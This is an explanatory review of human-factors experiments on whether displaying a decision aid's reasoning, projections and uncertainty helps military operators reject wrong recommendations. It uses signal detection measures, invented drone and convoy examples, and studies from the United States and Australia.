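# Does Showing an Automated Agent's Reasoning Help Operators Catch Its Wrong Recommendations?

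## The question and how experiments measure it

A decision aid is software that recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. Armed forces use such aids, or plan to, for choosing vehicles, routes and courses of action. The software is usually right, but when it is wrong, the person has to notice. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tested whether people notice more often when the screen also shows the software's reasoning, which they call automation transparency or agent transparency. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work up to the start of 2021, just over half of them in a military setting.

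Suppose an operator must choose between two drones for a search mission where speed is almost all that matters. The software calculates that drone 1 can reach the search area in 20 minutes and drone 2 in 26, so it recommends drone 1. But the calculation leaves out a thunderstorm on drone 1's route that will add 10 minutes to its flight, so drone 2 would arrive four minutes sooner. The operator has 30 seconds to accept the recommendation or send drone 2.

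The numbers are fictional, but the task is close to one from a real experiment. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), participants at the University of Western Australia worked through 120 missions of this sort. As in the example, the aid erred by omitting a hazard on a vehicle's path or getting the size of the hazard's effect wrong. The map showed every hazard with its effect in figures, so participants could always redo the sum. The fullest display added a bar graph of the aid's own calculation, with a small symbol above a bar for each hazard the aid had counted. If the aid had missed a storm, the graph had no symbol for it, but the score next to the graph looked as definite as any other.

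### Terms

An agent, or decision aid, is software that recommends an action to a human operator, who accepts or rejects it. Many papers call it "automation". The term "transparency" is more confusing because it has two nearly opposite uses. Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish "seeing-through", where a good interface makes the machine unnoticeable (as in controlling a robot from a distance), from "seeing-into", where the interface shows what the machine is doing and why. Research on advice uses the second sense, in which transparency is displayed information about what the agent recommends, why, and what it expects to happen if the operator follows the advice.

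Eight of those 17 experiments used displays based on the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). SAT level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes the agent projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

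In the storm case, a level 1 display shows "send drone 1", level 2 adds a list of factors that omits the storm, and level 3 adds an arrival time of 20 minutes. Chen and colleagues did not intend every display to include all three levels. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Experimenters have disagreed about which information belongs to which level, so two studies of "high transparency" may have used rather different displays.

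Reliability is the share of trials on which the agent is right, and experiments also differ in what they count as "right". Gegoff and colleagues counted a trial as reliable only if the aid's information was accurate and it recommended the better vehicle. If the aid miscalculated a hazard but still recommended the better vehicle, they counted the trial as unreliable. In other experiments with nearly the same task, only the recommendation has to be right. A "90% reliable" aid in Gegoff's sense therefore recommends the wrong vehicle on at most 10% of trials.

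The terms misuse and disuse, for two mistakes an operator can make, come from 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is accepting wrong advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. An operator could avoid disuse by accepting all advice, or misuse by rejecting all of it. Verification is the way to avoid both, and it means checking the advice against information that does not come from the agent's conclusion, such as the map in the storm case. Psychologists use the term automation bias when an operator treats the advice as a substitute for looking at the evidence.

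### Four outcomes and two measures

Every trial ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit | Disuse (a miss) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse (a false alarm) | Correct rejection |

The labels come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling two kinds of thing apart on imperfect evidence. Chen and colleagues applied it to the acceptance of advice in the report that introduced SAT. They wrote that a transparent display should produce high acceptance when the agent is right and high rejection when it is wrong. They also listed a fifth outcome, in which an operator rejects wrong advice but then chooses another wrong option. This cannot happen when there are only two drones to choose from, because rejecting the wrong one means sending the right one. It can happen in a task with many possible routes, where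 a count of rejections would overstate how often the operator rescued the mission.

Researchers turn the four counts into rates within each row of the table. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. The disuse rate is 1 minus the hit rate, and the misuse rate is 1 minus the correct-rejection rate, so the hit and correct-rejection rates determine all four.

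Many papers then combine the two numbers in a different way, to separate how well operators discriminate from how agreeable they are. The theory supposes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how right it looks. Correct recommendations look more right on average than wrong ones, but the impressions scatter, in two overlapping bell curves. The operator accepts whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Agreement bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With "accept" as the response:

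d' = z(hit rate) − z(misuse rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(misuse rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in proportion changes z more near 0 or 1 than near 0.50. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 adds 0.15 to z, while a rise from 0.88 to 0.94 adds 0.38. Hit rates in these experiments tend to be high, so a few extra acceptances of correct advice can change d' considerably.

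Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies them to language models, calls them the equal-variance estimators. A d' of 0 means the operator accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A c of 0 means the operator doesn't lean toward agreeing or disagreeing, and a negative c means the operator leans toward agreeing. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use the same convention in *Beyond AI advice*.

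Some researchers reverse this definition of a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) counts a caught error as a hit, which is natural if the job is checking. The switch leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing papers have to check how each one defines a hit.

The rates also depend on which cases are included and what counts as a hit. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and computed the rates only for cases where the human judgement and the software's advice differed. In these cases, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. A hit rate of 34% would be very poor in the drone task, but here it is low mostly because the easy cases, where people and software agreed, were excluded. *Dissociable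 effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, bases its misuse rate on only the incorrect cues that the operator actually saw. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when participants accepted correct advice and also correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate.

### An invented example

Suppose operators each complete 100 missions with an agent that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. With a plain display, they accept correct advice at a rate of 0.88 (the hit rate) and reject wrong advice at a rate of 0.70 (the correct-rejection rate). A second display adds the agent's reasoning, which raises the hit rate to 0.94 but leaves the correct-rejection rate at 0.70. The last row of the table shows a third hypothetical display, which improves only the correct-rejection rate.

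| Display (all figures invented) | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Overall accuracy | d' | c | Wrong advice accepted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.70 | 84.4% | 1.70 | −0.33 | 6 |
| With reasoning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 89.2% | 2.08 | −0.52 | 6 |
| Third display | 0.88 | 0.94 | 89.2% | 2.73 | 0.19 | 1.2 |

With the plain display, operators properly handle 0.88 × 80 = 70.4 of the correct recommendations and 0.70 × 20 = 14 of the wrong ones, for a total of 84.4 missions out of 100. The misuse rate is 0.30. Since z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d' is 1.175 + 0.524, or about 1.70, and c is −0.5 × (1.175 − 0.524), or about −0.33. With reasoning on display and the same misuse rate, z(0.94) is 1.555, so d' is about 2.08 and c is about −0.52.

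The display with reasoning improves the usual summary measures, raising accuracy by nearly five points and also increasing sensitivity. The whole improvement comes from operators accepting good advice they used to reject. They still accept 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations, as many as before. A paper could correctly report "more accurate use of automation" even though operators catch no more errors. The third display reaches the same overall accuracy by catching nearly five more errors per hundred missions, so no one could distinguish the two displays by accuracy alone.

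Sensitivity can rise even when operators catch no more errors. In the example, the reasoning display moves the two bell curves further apart, but the operators also lower their threshold by just enough that they accept the same share of wrong recommendations as before. The improvement therefore only leads them to accept more of the correct recommendations. Had they kept c at −0.33 with the better d' of 2.08, their hit rate would have been about 0.91 and their correct-rejection rate about 0.76, and they would have accepted between four and five wrong recommendations instead of six.

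If every mistake is equally serious, leaning towards acceptance is reasonable in the example, because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice. A negative c is therefore not proof of carelessness. On the equal-variance model, accuracy at this reliability and sensitivity is highest when c is about −0.67, a stronger lean towards acceptance than the one in the example. An operator with that c would accept about seven of the 20 wrong recommendations. Berger and colleagues make the general point that accepting advice more readily improves performance when the software is more accurate than the person.

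Overall accuracy doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting good advice may delay a drone by a few minutes, while accepting bad advice may lose a vehicle or put a convoy on a mined road. Overall accuracy instead weights each kind of mistake by how often the experimenter's agent happened to be right. An operator who accepts every recommendation from this agent scores 80% without catching any of the wrong ones. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the same operator would score 90%, better than anyone in the table.

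Real results can closely resemble the invented ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), students completed 100 drone missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one, and 25 recommendations in each set were wrong. Among the 64 students who saw no extra information about the aid's confidence, the hit rate rose from 0.85 to 0.91 with the full display, and the correct-rejection rate went from 0.72 to 0.73. Sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and c fell from −0.23 to −0.40. (Putting the average rates into the formula gives a lower d' because the published values are averages of individual participants' scores.) These students accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations under either display. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments from this line of work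 and also found that hits rose while correct rejections stayed flat.

### Reporting and precision

A study of whether operators catch errors has to report the correct-rejection rate separately for each display. Accuracy is not enough, for the reasons above, and neither is d' alone. A reader with both d' and c can recover the two rates, at least roughly, but a reader with only d' cannot distinguish the result in the second row of the invented table from an equal improvement on both kinds of advice.

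Even when a paper reports the correct-rejection rate, it is usually the paper's least precise number, because an agent that is mostly right produces few wrong recommendations. In the invented example, each operator sees 20, so a single mission shifts the operator's rate by five percentage points. An operator who rejects 14 of the 20 has an observed rate of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.85. The interval for an operator who accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations is narrower, from about 0.79 to 0.93. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used 50 missions per display and an aid that was wrong on 20% of them, which leaves ten wrong recommendations per person.

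Averaging over many participants reduces the problem a good deal but does not remove it. With 64 people and 25 wrong recommendations per display, as in the 2024 experiment, chance variation between trials alone gives the difference between displays a margin of about three percentage points either way. Any real differences in how people respond to the display would widen that margin. So a correct-rejection rate that is similar across displays in one experiment rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

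Experimenters could measure how often people catch wrong recommendations more precisely by using an agent that errs more often. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft chose a reliability of 75% partly because they wanted an aid good enough that people would rely on it but wrong often enough for the statistical analysis. But an aid that errs on a quarter of missions may make people warier than a more reliable one would. At 95% reliability, it would take 400 missions to get 20 wrong recommendations, and the 200 missions of the 2024 experiment, with training, already took two hours.

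Small counts cause another problem for d'. A participant who rejects every wrong recommendation has a misuse rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare two common corrections. One replaces the extreme rate with a value half a trial away from it, and the other adds half a trial to every cell of the table, whether or not any rate is extreme. The Western Australian experiments use the half-trial replacement, so a misuse rate of 0 becomes 0.5 divided by the number of trials with a wrong recommendation. That is 0.02 with 25 such trials and 0.05 with ten. Two operators who catch every error and have the same hit rate will therefore differ in d' by 0.41 if one saw 25 wrong recommendations and the other saw ten. This difference is larger than the 0.38 gain in d' from the reasoning display in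 the invented example.

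## Why shown reasoning could expose an error or hide it

Showing an agent's reasoning could help an operator catch a mistake, because the mistake may be visible in the reasoning. It could also make the operator less inclined to look for one. The same display could have both effects.

In an invented example, a supply convoy can reach a village by an east road or a west road. The east road normally takes 40 minutes and the west road 50, but today the ford on the east road is flooded and the detour adds 40 minutes. The agent recommends the east road anyway. If the operator accepts, the convoy will arrive 30 minutes later than it would by the west road.

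### How a display could expose the error

The display can expose the error only if four things happen. The display must show what the agent took into account, and the operator must have information about the roads from a source other than the agent. The operator must then compare the two and act on the mismatch by sending the convoy west.

A display that shows too little can keep operators from seeing what the system got wrong. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared three amounts of displayed information in the drone task. The middle display gave only the system's final score for each vehicle on each criterion, so a missed hazard and a miscalculated one both appeared only as a wrong score. Only the fullest display let operators tell the two apart, because it still showed the symbol for a miscalculated hazard, with the wrong number next to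 it.

Operators may also lack independent information to check a recommendation against. In a talk on imperfect automation, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) described an experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. After several blocks of faultless advice, an aid recommended a manoeuvre that solved one conflict but sent the aircraft into another aircraft's path. The standard radar screen shows traffic from above, so controllers could not easily see the danger. Half the participants also had a side view showing altitudes, and their performance dropped much less at this first failure. Wickens counts the side view as transparency, but it mainly showed the traffic itself, which controllers could use to check the advice.

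Information is also useless to someone who can't interpret it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that people can verify an answer only if they know the task well enough to recognise a correct one.

An operator who can see both the agent's list of factors and the map may still compare them badly. If the operator checks each factor against the map, every one will match, because the list leaves out the flood. To find the omission, the operator has to start from the map and check whether each hazard is on the list.

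An operator who notices the mismatch may still do nothing about it. Fok and Weld write that people often find it more convenient to explain away a conflict between an explanation and their own intuition. The operator might assume that the agent has a more recent report on the ford. Acting on every mismatch would also be a mistake. On 17.5% of missions in the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the system's error was too small to change its recommendation, so participants had to redo part of the calculation to tell whether an error changed the answer.

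### Which errors a display can reveal

How much a display can help also depends on what went wrong. The table shows four ways the agent could wrongly recommend the east road.

| Type of error | The true situation | What the display shows for the east road | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor left out | The flood adds 40 minutes | 40 minutes, no flood listed | A map that marks the flood |
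| Factor miscalculated | The flood adds 40 minutes | Flood, +4 minutes, total 44 | The true length of the detour |
| Knowledge the agent never had | The road is dry, but the commander is reserving it for ambulances | 40 minutes, every figure correct | Knowing the commander's intent |
| False input data | The flood adds 40 minutes | "Ford open, no delay", total 40 | A report from someone at the ford |

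A display of reasoning is best suited to exposing omissions and miscalculations, because in both cases the agent has mishandled information that the operator can also see. But a display that lists the factors without their sizes would reveal only the omission. The miscalculation would look fine because the flood would still be on the list.

In the ambulance case, everything on the display is true, so the list of road conditions and travel times wouldn't help the operator catch the wrong recommendation. The display might still help if it states the agent's goal, because "shortest travel time" could remind the operator that the commander has another priority.

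False data are even harder to catch. The display accurately shows the data the agent used, and if the operator's map draws on the same database, comparing the two will only make the operator more confident in the wrong route. Wickens reports a similar failure in a simulation of a space robot arm. A line on the screen showed operators where to steer, and for six trials it was right. On the seventh, the line still showed the system's plan accurately, but the system had the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. Operators did worse when an autopilot followed the line for them than when they steered along it themselves.

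### How the same display could hide an error

The pessimistic prediction is based on automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of computerised aircraft, used the term for errors that come from treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They described two types: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive, as an operator would by accepting the east road.

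In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how common such errors were among students in a simple flight simulation. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that their monitoring aid was not. The aid gave six directives that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't obviously explain this, because they estimated that its directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also had a continuous tracking task, which may have kept them from looking at the gauges much.

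Skitka distinguishes two possible causes of commission errors. People may not look at the other evidence, or they may look at it but give it less weight than the aid's advice. Showing the aid's reasoning could help people who don't look, by putting the evidence next to the recommendation, but it would do little for people who see the evidence and discount it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

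Displayed reasoning could make the bias worse if people take detail as a sign of competence. A bar graph with exact figures looks like careful work even if the figures are wrong. In the 2025 drone experiment, average trust was 2.14 on a five-point scale with the middle display and 2.57 with the fullest one. The system was equally accurate in both conditions, and participants with the fullest display were no better at judging whether its information was correct. Some of the extra trust may reflect convenience, since participants also found the fullest display more usable. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, concluded that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals.

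### Whether checking seems worth it

Operators also have other things to look at. Engineers who model supervisory monitoring, the job of watching over a mostly automatic system, assume that people look where they expect the most useful information for the least effort. Wickens uses a version called SEEV, in which the chance of looking at a part of the screen depends on

salience − effort + expectancy + value.

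In SEEV, salience is how much an area catches the eye, effort is how hard it is to move attention there, expectancy is how often something happens there, and value is the importance of the task it serves. A model built on SEEV predicted how often people in the robot arm experiment would hit or nearly hit a hazard, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results. The correlation covers only three conditions, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. People also did worse than the model predicted, which Wickens attributes to looking without taking in what they saw.

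The same idea gives a simple rule for the convoy. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − r) × q × L > k

where r is the agent's reliability, q is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose L is 30 minutes, q is 0.9, and the check costs the operator the equivalent of 2 minutes. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, a check saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes on average, so it is well worth doing. At 95% reliability it saves only 1.35 minutes, and a sensible operator would skip it.

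Showing the agent's reasoning can make an operator more or less likely to check its recommendations. If the display halves the time a check takes to 1 minute, checking becomes worthwhile even when the agent is 95% reliable. But if polished reasoning leads the operator to believe that an 80% reliable agent is 95% reliable, and a check still takes 2 minutes, the operator stops checking when it would still be worthwhile.

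The recommendation itself may also make the supporting information seem less worth reading. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in 2025 by showing participants the same information with and without a recommendation. Participants correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and on 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but tiny. They had also expected the extra information to improve choices more when there was no recommendation, but they did not find this. If anything, the information improved choices only when there was a recommendation.

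### How advice slows disagreement

People who do look at the evidence may still find it harder to disagree with advice. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021), 24 people judged whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 judgements, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Participants took 2.48 seconds on average to overrule wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds to answer correctly on matched trials without advice.

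The researchers fitted a model with two counters, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Evidence from the screen fills the counters, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Advice could speed up the counter it favours (excitation) or slow down the other one (inhibition). Both happened, but inhibition was much stronger.

Strickland and colleagues see this as a safeguard against misuse, because slowing one counter can't trigger an answer by itself and people still have to take in evidence about the aircraft before they respond. That seems right, but when the advice is wrong, the slowed counter is the one for the correct answer. Participants whose accuracy rose most with correct advice also tended to lose the most accuracy with wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), even though accepting wrong advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting correct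 advice. The effect may not be specific to software, since *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* fitted a similar model to medical decisions and found the same accumulation rates for human and AI advice.

Strickland and colleagues did not show participants the automated agent's reasoning, so applying their model to transparency is speculative. Reasons that favour the recommendation might act as more advice and slow disagreement further. A visible mistake in those reasons might instead speed up the model's counter for disagreeing.

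If showing reasoning has both helpful and harmful effects, they could cancel out. Suppose operators with a plain display check 80% of recommendations, and a check catches 90% of errors. They catch 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of wrong recommendations. Now suppose that with reasoning displayed, a check catches 96% of errors, but operators check only 75% of recommendations. They still catch 72%. An unchanged correct-rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that the display had no effect on how people check.

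### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Fok and Weld offer a way to predict whether shown reasoning will expose an error or hide it. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that an accurate account of the software's reasoning often doesn't help with this. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way out takes a long search, but if the software draws its proposed path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall.

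Verifying that an option is the best one is harder than verifying that it works. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest path. They conjecture that drawing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help, because the person still couldn't compare it with the paths to the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Even then, the person has to trust that each path drawn is the shortest to its exit. The convoy problem also requires comparing options, so if a display explains only the east road, the operator has to assess the west road without help.

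They also describe two ways an explanation can mislead. It can be plausible but wrong, as when the agent gives a sensible list of road conditions that omits a flood. Or the explanation can be faulty when the recommendation is right, which can lead the operator to reject good advice. An operator who spots a bad recommendation still has to find a better one. That is easy with two roads, but with twenty it may mean solving the problem from scratch.

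Fok and Weld support this with a list of 29 tasks from studies of machine-learning explanations. People and software together clearly beat either one alone in only five tasks, the same five in which the explanation let people verify the software's answer. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

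Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, predicted in advance that an explanation would reduce misuse only if it made checking the advice much easier than solving the task unaided. They reasoned that people compare the ease of accepting advice with the effort of checking it or solving the task themselves. They tested the prediction on 340 people using mazes of three sizes and software that was right 80% of the time. Drawing the proposed path reduced misuse in the largest mazes but not in the two smaller sizes, where it presumably saved less work.

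The maze is a favourable case, however, because every wrong path went through a wall, so the explanation itself showed the error. A list that omits a flood doesn't show that anything is missing. The drone task also looks more like a small maze than a large one. In the 2025 experiment, participants took 15.7 seconds to reach a correct decision with the fullest display and 14.2 seconds with no display of reasoning, averaged over missions with and without a recommendation. If time is a fair guide to effort, checking with the display took no less effort than working from the map, and on the cost-benefit account the display shouldn't have reduced misuse much.

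### Predictions for the experiments

These accounts imply different effects of reliability. If operators always compare the agent's reasoning with their own information, the display should help them catch errors however reliable the agent is. If they check only when it seems worthwhile, they should miss a larger share of errors as reliability rises, and the display should help less unless it makes checking take very little effort. Strickland, Loft and colleagues also studied aircraft conflicts in *Automated decision aids* (2023) and found some support for selective checking. Participants mostly treated a 75% reliable aid as an adviser, but they took the advice of a 95% reliable aid directly as evidence for the answer.

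Time pressure should hurt correct rejections more than hits, because rejecting bad advice usually requires a comparison that accepting good advice doesn't. Operators also need time to inhibit the impulse to accept. As time gets shorter, the display should help more if it replaces a long calculation with a quick comparison, but less if it mainly adds material to read. In the latter case, operators may fall back on the recommendation.

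The type of error should matter most. A detailed display should help operators catch omissions and miscalculations if they have a good map. It should help with errors about a commander's intent only if it prompts operators to think about goals. It shouldn't help with false data unless operators have a separate source, and it could even do harm by adding convincing detail to a wrong recommendation. The Western Australian drone experiments use only omissions and miscalculations, with the correct figures on the map, so they test transparency on the errors it is most likely to expose.

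## Experiments on choosing between drone plans

The experiments on drone plans began with errors that an agent makes because it lacks a fact the operator has. Displaying the agent's reasoning should be a poor way to expose such errors. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants defended a military base with two unmanned vehicles in the air, two on land and two at sea. ("UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any of these kinds.) For each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice, and the participant had to pick one.

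Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In every set of eight, plan A was wrong three times because the agent lacked some information, such as a change in the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants could get this information from the four messages they received while monitoring the vehicles before each mission. These were messages such as patrol reports, vehicle updates or notes from the commander, and two of the four mattered for the choice.

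Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed this and similar experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The first of the three displays (SAT level 1) showed only the plan, such as which sector to search and with which boat. The second added the agent's reasoning, using a text box of factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicle's suitability, and a "sprocket", which was a wheel with a wedge for each factor. The third added level 3 information, including what the agent was unsure of. It showed uncertainty by making the relevant wedge and vehicle icon transparent, and with text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

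| Display | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasoning | 0.87 | 0.67 | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasoning, projection and uncertainty | 0.89 | 0.81 | 86% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Bhaskara gives the hit and correct-rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the gain over the sparsest one, so subtracting the gain gives the rates in the first row. The other columns are calculated from these rates and the split of five correct recommendations to three wrong ones. The values of d' and c are approximate because they use group averages.

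With the bare plan, participants rejected 55% of wrong recommendations, slightly more than the half they would have rejected by tossing a coin. Their overall accuracy of 68% was also only a little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always choosing plan A. Adding the reasoning raised hits by 11 points and correct rejections by 12, to about 67%. The fullest display barely changed hits but raised correct rejections by another 14 points, to about 81%.

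Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information led participants to question the agent. Compared with the second row of the table, the correct-rejection rate rose to 0.81 and the hit rate rose to 0.89, so participants were also telling good advice from bad more accurately. If they had only become warier, moving the threshold far enough to reach the same correct-rejection rate would have lowered the hit rate to about 0.75, because they would have rejected more good advice too. But the fullest display added projected outcomes along with the uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

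Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. They trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the bare plan, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. The correct-rejection rate was also highest with the fullest display, even though higher trust can be a warning sign.

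The questionnaire separately measured trust in the agent's analysis of information, which didn't differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the supporting information was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. The experiment therefore didn't test whether participants would believe a polished display containing a wrong number.

### Why reasoning helped with missing knowledge

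These results are better than the theory would suggest. In the convoy example, the agent didn't know that the commander was saving the dry road for ambulances, so the operator could find nothing wrong in its list of road conditions. Mercado's participants faced the same kind of error, but seeing the agent's reasoning still helped them.

The messages probably explain much of this. Suppose the commander has just written that the search must stay hidden, and the agent recommends the fastest boat. The participant already knows about the need for concealment and only has to see that the agent didn't consider it. The plan alone doesn't show why the agent chose that boat, but a wheel with a large wedge for speed and none for concealment does.

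Uncertainty statements could work in a similar way. If a patrol report has just described fog, a statement that the agent is unsure how fog will affect speed could help the participant notice that the report matters. This is a guess, but it fits the results, in which correct rejections rose and hits did not fall.

The measurements are also rather coarse. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so one decision changed that person's correct-rejection rate by 33 percentage points. If every decision were independent, an experiment like this with 30 participants would have 90 wrong recommendations per display and a margin of error of eight to ten points either way for each rate. Bhaskara reports both increases in correct rejections as statistically significant, but their true size could be quite different from 12 and 14 points.

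### Separating projection from uncertainty

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same base-defence task with a new interface. IMPACT was a US military project on planning software for mixed teams of unmanned vehicles, and both experiments used simplified versions of its interface. As before, the agent offered plans A and B and was wrong in about three missions out of eight.

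This time even the sparsest display included reasoning. It showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with short written reasons for both plans. For example, the reasons in one case were that a drone called Hawk was the fastest aircraft and that Panther, another vehicle, could avoid pedestrians. The second display added projections, such as how well each plan would do on each factor. The third added uncertainty by showing information the agent lacked and the assumption it had made instead. In one mission the agent had no information about how long a search would take, so it assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly.

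Participants did best with the fullest display, whether the agent's advice was right or wrong. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe the improvement as "most evident in correct rejections", and hits showed the same trend. The clearest difference was between the fullest display and the one with reasoning alone, so showing projection and uncertainty together helped. The evidence that showing uncertainty helps on its own is weaker, although the experiment was designed to isolate its effect.

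In both American experiments, participants rejected more wrong advice when a display of reasoning also included projections and uncertainty. Only Mercado and colleagues could test whether reasoning itself helps, and they found that it did, because Stowers and colleagues had no display without reasoning. The replication also came from much the same team. Rupp, Chen and Barnes worked on both experiments, and Chen and Barnes had helped create the SAT model behind the displays.

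Two of the side effects didn't replicate. Chan (2017) notes in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, a thesis on a related task, that participants took longer with the fullest display than with reasoning alone, whereas Mercado and colleagues had found no such delay. Participants also found the fullest display the least usable. They trusted the agent's decisions most with the second display, which had projections but no uncertainty. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the second display, even though people caught the most errors with the fullest one.

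The displays in these experiments also differ in how much they help people compare plans. Fok and Weld conjectured that people can check whether an option is the best only if they have comparable information about the alternatives. Stowers and colleagues' display was good for comparison because it gave reasons and projected results for both plans. Many decision aids justify only the option they recommend, so the result from that experiment may not apply to them.

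### An experiment that reviewers read in opposite ways

Bhaskara later led a similar experiment in Australia, published in *Applied Ergonomics* in 2021. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency increased automation bias, made participants less likely to reject wrong advice, and made them worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. This is nearly the opposite of Mercado's result.

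However, the review by van de Merwe and colleagues seems to list the same experiment as evidence that transparency improves decision accuracy. It describes a task in which participants chose the best vehicle with advice from an agent called "the Recommender".

Both descriptions could be right. In an invented example, an agent is right 80% of the time, and operators with a plain display have a hit rate of 0.80 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.80. With a second display, the hit rate rises to 0.90 and the correct-rejection rate falls to 0.60. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, because there are four times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. But d' falls from 1.68 to 1.53, and operators accept twice as many wrong recommendations. Someone worried about missed errors would therefore reject the second display, even though the accuracy figures alone favor it. The reviewers may also have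 disagreed for another reason, such as looking at different pairs of displays.

Later drone experiments at the University of Western Australia mostly fall between these results, with more hits but about the same rate of correct rejections. Taken together, the Australian experiments give little support to the large gains in correct rejections that the American experiments found.

The type of error may explain part of the difference. In the American experiments, everything on the display was true, but participants had a message that the agent had not received. In the later Australian experiments, the agent left out or miscalculated a hazard, so participants had to find the fault in a set of figures. It may be easier to notice that the agent lacks the latest order than to check its calculations.

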